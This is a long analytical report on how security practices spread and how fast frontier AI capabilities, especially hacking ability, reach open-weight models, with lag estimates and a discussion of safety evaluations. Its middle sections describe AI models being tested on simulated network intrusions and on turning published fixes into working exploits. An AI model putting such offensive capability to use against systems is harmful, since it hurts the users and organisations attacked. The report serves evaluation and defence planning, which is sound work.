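| Multi-factor login | 1980s | Account holders | 70% of employees whose firms use Okta (2025) |
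| Memory-safe languages for system software | 2015 (Rust) | Programmers | About 45% of the code in 172 critical open-source projects (2024) |
| Signed domain-name records (DNSSEC) | 1997 | Domain owners | 7% of domains (2025) |

### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, so someone on the same café network can't read a password or alter a page. The website needs a certificate from an outside organisation confirming that an encryption key belongs to its domain. For two decades, mostly banks, shops and large companies had one. According to Conffab's *10 Years of Let’s Encrypt Certificates*, certificates were expensive and painful to install, so small sites did without. Site owners had to buy and install them, though visitors got most of the benefit.

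Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, eliminated the price of a certificate and most of the work of getting one. Software on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the domain, for example by posting a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt checks the proof and issues the certificate, and the software repeats the process before the certificate expires. Nobody has to handle the request at either end, and *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* credits this automation with making the certificates free. The procedure is now an internet standard, according to *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific. In one year, the number of websites using Let's Encrypt rose from 492 million to 762 million, according to ISRG (2025).

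Browser makers pressured websites to adopt HTTPS. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", so customers could see when a site lacked a certificate. Google later announced that Chrome would turn on its "Always Use Secure Connections" setting by default from October 2026, according to FeedBagel's *HTTPS Adoption *doubled* this year*.

The credit is hard to divide between the two changes. ISRG counts the rise from below 30%, but Willison (2025) reports that the share of Firefox traffic was already 39% at the start of 2016, before Let's Encrypt had issued its millionth certificate. So part of the growth came too early for Let's Encrypt to have caused it. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) doesn't claim that Let's Encrypt deserves all the credit. Each change probably needed the other, because warnings would have been hard on small sites while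 certificates were expensive, and many owners would have had little reason to get even a free certificate without the warnings.

Poorer countries fell behind on car safety and drug testing, but not on web encryption. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and finds encryption on 99.7% of requests from people in Nigeria and 96.9% in Canada. Only China, at 86.8%, was far below the rest, and Cloudflare carries little traffic there. These figures are probably too high for the web as a whole, because Cloudflare gives its own customers certificates automatically. But it makes sense that rates are similar across most countries, since a website's owner sets up encryption once for visitors everywhere. Encryption protects the connection but doesn't stop visitors from trusting a fraudulent site, since fraudsters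 can get free certificates too.

### Updates and logins

An automatic update doesn't require even the small effort a website owner has to make. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared the share of each browser's users who had the newest version three weeks after its release. Chrome, which updated without asking, reached 97%. Firefox, which asked first, reached 85%. Opera, whose users had to install each new version themselves, reached 24%. Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome, but the gap is too wide for bias to explain.

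The software maker pays to test and deliver updates. The updates protect users, and also strangers, because criminals use hijacked computers to attack other people. Businesses are warier of automatic updates than households are, and they have some reason to be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A firm that tests every update before installing it avoids that danger but stays vulnerable to attackers for longer.

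Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. The account holder gets most of the protection but has to spend a little more time on each login. The website has to help people who lose their phones, and may lose customers who find the extra step annoying.

Adoption of multi-factor login has depended almost entirely on whether users or the service decides. Twitter left the choice to users, and 2.6% of active accounts had it at the end of 2021. Google switched it on for more than 150 million people that year and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began to require it in 2023, and about 95% of the contributors it told to enrol that year did so. Other services might do less well, because programmers find the extra step easier than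 most people do and Google chose accounts that already had a way to recover a lost login. Still, this is about as clean a test as software offers of whether safety spreads faster by default or by requirement. Websites can also enforce a requirement more easily than police can enforce seat belt laws, because they can check every login and refuse the ones that fail.

### Signatures that visitors never see

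The domain name system translates a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send visitors to the wrong computer. With DNSSEC, a domain's owner attaches digital signatures to its records, and resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, reject answers whose signatures don't match. This works only if the owner signs the records and the resolver checks them. In 2025, according to CircleID, resolvers checked signatures for 36% of queries, while owners had signed 7% of domains. An internet provider can turn on checking for all its customers at once, but each domain has to be signed separately.

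The operators of the root, from which all other domain names descend, signed it with DNSSEC in 2010, according to Verisign. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that by 2023 about 92% of top-level domains such as .com had signatures, but only 4.3% of the names ending in .com did. Signing is only slightly more common among popular domains. In September 2026, 10.4% of the queries to Cloudflare's public lookup service were for signed domains, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

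Signing gives a domain owner little benefit. Browsers don't warn about unsigned domains, so customers don't notice. An owner who mishandles the signatures can also make the site unreachable for everyone whose provider checks them. HTTPS already catches many forged addresses, because the impostor's computer usually lacks a valid certificate for the domain. Some of the low adoption may therefore reflect sensible judgement rather than neglect. Internet providers also disagree about the value of checking, and APNIC (2025) found some turning it on while others turned it off.

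Adoption rises when someone else pays for the work or does it. The Dutch registry gave domain sellers a discount for names signed with DNSSEC, and more than half of .nl domains are now signed. Registries in Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Sweden, among others, have automated part of the work, much as Let's Encrypt did for web certificates. The same automation could do the most good in .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domains. But APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) explains that .com can't use it without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. The need for approval is delaying a safety practice that ICANN could instead require.

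### Safer languages and old code

In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a task, and attackers can often exploit such errors. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust prevent nearly all of them. Microsoft said in 2019 that memory errors caused about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year. The AI company Anthropic's models have also found flaws in open-source software, and most of those that Anthropic (2026) lists by type are memory errors.

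Most new business software already uses a memory-safe language. Switching is harder for operating systems, browsers and other software that needs speed and close control of the hardware. Rust became a practical choice for such software only after 2015. Developers must learn a new language, and rewriting old code that works is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Users get most of the benefit, but they can't tell which language a program is written in. CISA and its partners found that 52% of the 172 critical open-source projects they studied contained code written in a memory-unsafe language.

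That installed base of old code matters less than one might expect. Google left most of Android's old code alone and wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, and the number of memory errors also fell. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in recent code, since people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. Old code can therefore become safer over time, provided that someone keeps repairing it.

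### Log4j after four years

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let outsiders take over a program by sending it specially written text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix within days, but attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit the flaw in the first three days, according to ITPro's *Log4j*.

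The president of the Apache Software Foundation told the US Senate that more than a month after the Log4Shell vulnerability was disclosed, about 30% of Log4j downloads were still of the unpatched version, at a rate of 10,000 an hour (ASIS International, *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*). Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java components, put the vulnerable share at 40% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that it was still 13% in 2025, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Adoption of the fix therefore rose steeply and then levelled off before it was complete.

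Download counts probably exaggerate how many programs are at risk, because an automated system can download the same old version thousands of times. Two years after the original Log4j flaw was disclosed, the security company Veracode looked at applications instead and found that 2.8% of the 38,278 using Log4j still had the flaw. But Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked, so they are probably more careful than most.

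About 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a safer version, according to Sonatype, which also sells tools for finding such components, so a lack of fixes explains little of their continued use. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* attributes it partly to developers who choose a version once and never revisit it, and partly to hidden dependencies. A developer may use a component that contains another component that contains Log4j, without knowing it. Old components also don't wear out as cars do, and developers keep building them into new programs.

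Firms that know about a flaw can still take weeks to fix it. Fortune (2026) describes teams filing tickets, patching systems one at a time and trying not to disrupt the business. Delay can do serious harm. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017 for the flaw behind WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The attack came 59 days later and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts (Ezra and Zhang, 2026, *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*).

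### Less time to patch

According to figures from the security company Mandiant, cited by Ezra and Zhang, attackers in 2018 and 2019 first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its disclosure. The average fell to 32 days in 2021–22 and five in 2023, and by 2025 it was seven days before disclosure. Many attackers were therefore finding flaws before the software's maker announced them, and even instant patching would have been too late to stop those attacks. Ezra and Zhang, who write for an investment firm, acknowledge that most of the change came before AI agents were any good at hacking.

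AI has since made known flaws easier to exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. The model succeeded against all six recent Firefox releases the researchers tested but failed against Chrome. The researchers also reported another flaw to Firefox's maker, which repaired it. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then to ship them faster, although both browsers already update every week.

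Patching differs from the safety practices in cars and houses because a published fix can help attackers reach the people who haven't installed it, whereas a neighbour's seat belt doesn't make anyone else's crash worse. The faster attackers can read fixes, the more dangerous it is to install them late. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders limited extra time.

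Defenders also have many more flaws to deal with. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public list of known flaws by 13 November 2026. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to find flaws. Microsoft alone fixed about 972 flaws in September, up from 570 in July (Schneier, 2026).

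Fixes for security flaws have not kept pace with discoveries in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found. In early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Anthropic's summary counts 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

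Even 12% looks low, but many of the reports were new. The number of findings with public ledger entries rose from 2,736 to 7,349 in the eight weeks before the count, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells competing data on flaws, regards the low number of fixes as a failure, but its criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as real flaws, all of low severity, and had nine still to assess.

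There aren't enough skilled people to check the reports. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that it hasn't yet had the capacity to pass on some flaws it has confirmed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search in which someone checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, so slower but better reporting may protect more users than sending maintainers many unchecked findings.

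### Is AI helping attackers more than defenders?

A doubling in recorded flaws doesn't mean software has become twice as dangerous, since most of the flaws presumably existed already, and defenders can't repair a flaw until someone finds it. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. They had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

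Even if the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws rises as more flaws are found. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they exploit about 670 out of 48,150 and about 1,400 out of 100,222. Google counts far fewer flaws as exploited, but it also recorded a rise, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total. Neither count measures how much damage the attacks did, and attackers may simply have switched to newer flaws.

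AI can also do some of the repairs. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered open-source projects free scans, and *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) says the reports include proposed fixes. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those issues may be much less serious than the ones it reports to others, but a company can fix its own code without waiting for a volunteer maintainer to read a report.

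Experts who spoke to Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect AI eventually to find and patch flaws before attackers do, and to write safer code in the first place. For the next two to three years, though, they expect attackers to automate their work before defenders gain much from AI. That forecast seems plausible for organisations that patch by hand. Browser and phone makers that can update their users within days have a much smaller gap to close.

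### What European law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling digital products in the European Union. It covers hardware and software, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second notice.

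Some companies will struggle to meet the EU's new vulnerability reporting rules. A former US cybersecurity official quoted in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) says that many lack accurate lists of the software in their products. A company that doesn't know its product contains the logging library Log4j can't report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in that library.

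The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, list each product's main software components, and provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, usually at least five years. These updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user opts out. Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order unsafe products off the market.

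The Act therefore gives thousands of products the same conditions that helped HTTPS and GitHub's login rule spread. It does less about software that firms write for their own use, which probably includes many old copies of Log4j. Manufacturers must also report attacks on older products, but they don't have to make those products meet the new standard unless they substantially modify them. A cheap router that went on sale in 2026 without a way to update it can stay online as long as its owner keeps it plugged in.

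## How quickly do AI capabilities spread, and how much time does that leave?

Once a company has trained an AI model, copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Most of the strongest models are closed, so their developers keep the parameters and sell access over the internet. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test and the date. The average country waited 45 years to adopt the major technologies of the past two centuries.

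Researchers measure how quickly AI capabilities spread by the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower's model reaching it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence, and a follower is any developer that reaches the same level later, whatever its size or country.

### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An analysis from October 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag at three months.

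The four months and the 8 points are hard to reconcile. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. Some of the discrepancy may arise because new models come out in uneven jumps. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, but its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Four months is a rough average and may be too low.

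The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and judged it about eight months behind. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

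1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on mathematics competitions, but on a private CAISI test of translating programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, sometimes by accident. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore probably the better guide to how DeepSeek's model handles unfamiliar work, even though an American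 agency has some interest in finding American models ahead.

The lag had shortened by the summer. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, comparable in capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

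*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, dated 3 December. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest figure. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

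There is little sign that the gap is about to close. In June, Dborin (2026) reported in *Prediction* that the lag on one popular index was shrinking, but that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. Half joking, he fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag and extended it until it reached zero, on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of three months using a different index from the same company.

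### Lags in hacking ability

A general index can hide large differences between skills, and hacking matters more than most because criminals can use it immediately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and finding software flaws. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest about ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

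AISI also tests models in simulated networks, where they must plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. Overall, it puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

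Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. By Raschka's measure, it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did much worse than the leading American models. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders.

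Even so, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, and the network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. But if the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

A month after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that is stronger at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind them on Epoch AI's hacking index.

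In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own from start to finish, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and concludes that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Yet a lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing but less well. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restrictions gained useful time.

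| Estimate | What it measures | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Best open-weight models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
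| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December |

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on one set of tests, because every test suits the models of its time. On an old test, leaders and followers may both score nearly 100%, so the followers seem to have caught up. AISI says its setup probably slightly understates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

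Release dates can understate how far followers lag behind a leading company, because the company may finish a model months before releasing it. If it finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in August, the published lag is four months but the real lag is seven. The three months before release help defenders only if the company warns them or gives them access. Followers can also delay their releases, which would make the real lag shorter than it looks.

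### How capabilities reach followers

Published methods let one company build on another's research. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai adapted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing needed to process long documents, and used it in GLM-5.2. Downloadable weights let a company or government skip the most expensive stage of development by taking a finished model and training it further for its own purposes. GLM-5.2's licence allows commercial use.

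Costs are falling for both training and use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 and came out less than six months later. The estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big saving. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less successful DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from published security fixes for roughly $1,000 each.

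Followers can also use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training their own model to imitate them. An April 2026 White House memorandum argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

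Outsiders can't tell how much each channel contributes. Z.ai has not disclosed the data or the specific methods it used to train GLM-5.2, and none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included a full account of the training data. This makes it hard to know whether banning distillation or keeping research secret would do more to slow the spread, since each would achieve little if most progress comes through the other channel.

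### Using, running and building a model

A country can have AI in three senses. Its people can use a model that someone else operates, which takes little more than an internet connection and a way to pay. Its organisations can run their own copy of a model, which takes chips and engineers. Its developers can build a model themselves, which at the frontier also takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and skill.

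Most people can't yet run a strong model at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. But anyone can rent bigger machines. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Less demanding models already run almost anywhere. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on a phone without a signal.

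Building models is more concentrated. A small country can train its own, as a Swiss public consortium did on public supercomputers before releasing the model's weights, data and code, but training one near the frontier is much harder. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the head of an American security company argues that even China lacks the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Later figures suggest that such shortages delay Chinese developers by months rather than years.

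Safety practices spread differently depending on whether people use a hosted model, run their own copy or build one. People who use a hosted model get the operator's filters and monitoring automatically, much as car buyers get stability control. An organisation that runs its own copy gets the model's abilities without the monitoring, and can remove most of the other safeguards. It also gains some security, because no foreign supplier can switch the model off. A country whose developers build models has to decide for itself what they should test before release.

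### What counts as being in time

A follower doesn't have to adopt a safety practice as soon as the leader does. It has to adopt the practice before it reaches the capability that makes the practice necessary. Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous capability in month 0 and adopts the matching practice in month p. If the follower's capability lag is L and its safety lag (how long after the leader it adopts the practice) is S, the follower is in time when

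p + S ≤ L

Suppose a follower is five months behind the leader. If the leader began testing for a dangerous capability two months before reaching it, p is −2, and the follower can take up to seven months to copy the tests. If the leader began three months after reaching it, the follower has only two months. Comparing the two lags alone can therefore mislead, because whether the follower copies the tests in time also depends on when the leader started testing.

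The deadline for a safety practice also depends on the harm. If the danger is that outsiders will misuse an open-weight model, developers have to act by the day they release the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai therefore tested in time, whether or not the controls were effective. If the danger is that a model will misbehave inside the company that built it, the practice has to be in place before staff start using the model.

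The preparation window is the time defenders have between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. For the kind of hacking that Mythos Preview introduced in April, the window lasted between four and five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August. It may still be open for the most difficult attacks, which GLM-5.3 handles less well. The window was much shorter for defenders without access to Mythos Preview, who could read Anthropic's warnings but could not use the model to search their own software.

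### What would happen if the leader stopped

The lags in the table describe followers trailing leaders who keep advancing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on agreements to pause AI, Gan (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead.

Catch-up usually takes longer than the calendar lag because a follower copies as well as invents. In Gan's model, its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows down. If the follower had been keeping pace, and u is the ratio of copied progress to its own at the moment of the halt,

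catch-up time = calendar lag × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower six months behind that copies nothing needs six months to catch up. If it copies half its progress (u = 1), it needs 8.3 months, and if it copies four fifths (u = 4), it needs about 12 months.

So two followers with the same measured lag could take very different amounts of time to catch up after the leader pauses. While the leader keeps going, a follower that keeps pace reaches today's frontier after one calendar lag. If the leader stops, the wait could double. Gan's own version of the model has a six-month lag, a 12-month catch-up time and a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress by copying. He takes both times from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and derives the 81% from them. Nobody has measured the share that comes from copying, so the 12 months is little more than a guess.

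The extra time also shrinks if computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, both sides agree to pause, but the follower secretly breaks the agreement. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it cheated at the start, less than its six-month lag.

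### Are a few months enough?

In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argued that governments will struggle to stop a capability from spreading as it gets cheaper, and would do better to use that period to strengthen society's defences. The estimates in the table support the first half of her argument, since they all show a buffer but none that lasts years.

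The record on using the buffer is less encouraging. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. But by early November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Toner's proposal depends on defenders being able to act within the buffer, which many could not do in this case.

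Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is more time. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. Organisations have to change how they work before they can use a technology widely. With electricity this took decades, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adjust to AI. Like Toner, they favour strengthening defences over trying to stop AI from spreading.

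Their argument fits what is known about ordinary use. Nearly half of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2024, but only for a small share of their working hours. But open-weight models have since spread quickly into real work. Cloutier and colleagues think almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, now processes 40 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

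Slow adoption is less reassuring when it comes to misuse. A bank may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal gang needs only to download a model and learn to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that attacks also face obstacles outside the laboratory, and the evidence partly supports them. The simulated networks lack active defenders, and attackers still exploit only a small share of known flaws. However, defenders are also slow to adopt AI, and a hospital that takes years to adopt it for paperwork will probably take years to adopt it for security.

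Others think a few months is too short, even if defenders can use open-weight models too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Open release gives a tool to defenders who had no access to Mythos Preview, but attackers get it at the same time.

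The history of older safety practices supports Papadatos only for some defences. Chrome's automatic updates reached nearly all its users within three weeks, but encryption took about five years to spread across most of the web, and American workplace safety standards take even longer to write. A lag of four to seven months is enough for defences that one company can deliver to everyone, but far too short for those that need a new law, new equipment or thousands of separate decisions.

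Slower defences can still be ready in time if people start on them before the capability appears. General progress at the frontier has been steady enough to make an early start reasonable, but AISI considers the April 2026 jump in hacking ability one of the largest it has seen, so its exact date would have been hard to predict. A hospital that started replacing its outdated computers at the beginning of 2025 had about twenty months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, compared with less than five months if it waited for the announcement of Mythos Preview.

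## Are smaller developers and other countries adopting AI safety evaluations?

Work on defences can start early only if someone finds out what a new model can do before its public release. Leading American developers have tested for severe dangers under published policies since 2023, and other developers have followed unevenly. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a policy that covers as many topics as Google DeepMind's. DeepSeek, whose models are less than a year behind the best American ones, published its first policy on 3 December 2026, more than three years after the first such policy by any developer.

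### How the tests work

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might use an AI model to do severe harm and how. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, finds that companies most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, hack, or automate AI research, which could speed up AI development.

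The company then sets a threshold. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

The cheapest tests are exam questions. Others give the model a longer task or measure how much it helps people. Anthropic used all three kinds on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The company gave the model public biology questions, had it try to automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and ran trials with novices.

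Trials with people are slow and expensive. Suppose 20 novices plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 others use only a search engine. If nine succeed with the model and three without it, the testers need more people to tell whether the model helped, because chance would produce a gap that wide in roughly one such trial in twelve even if the model made no difference.

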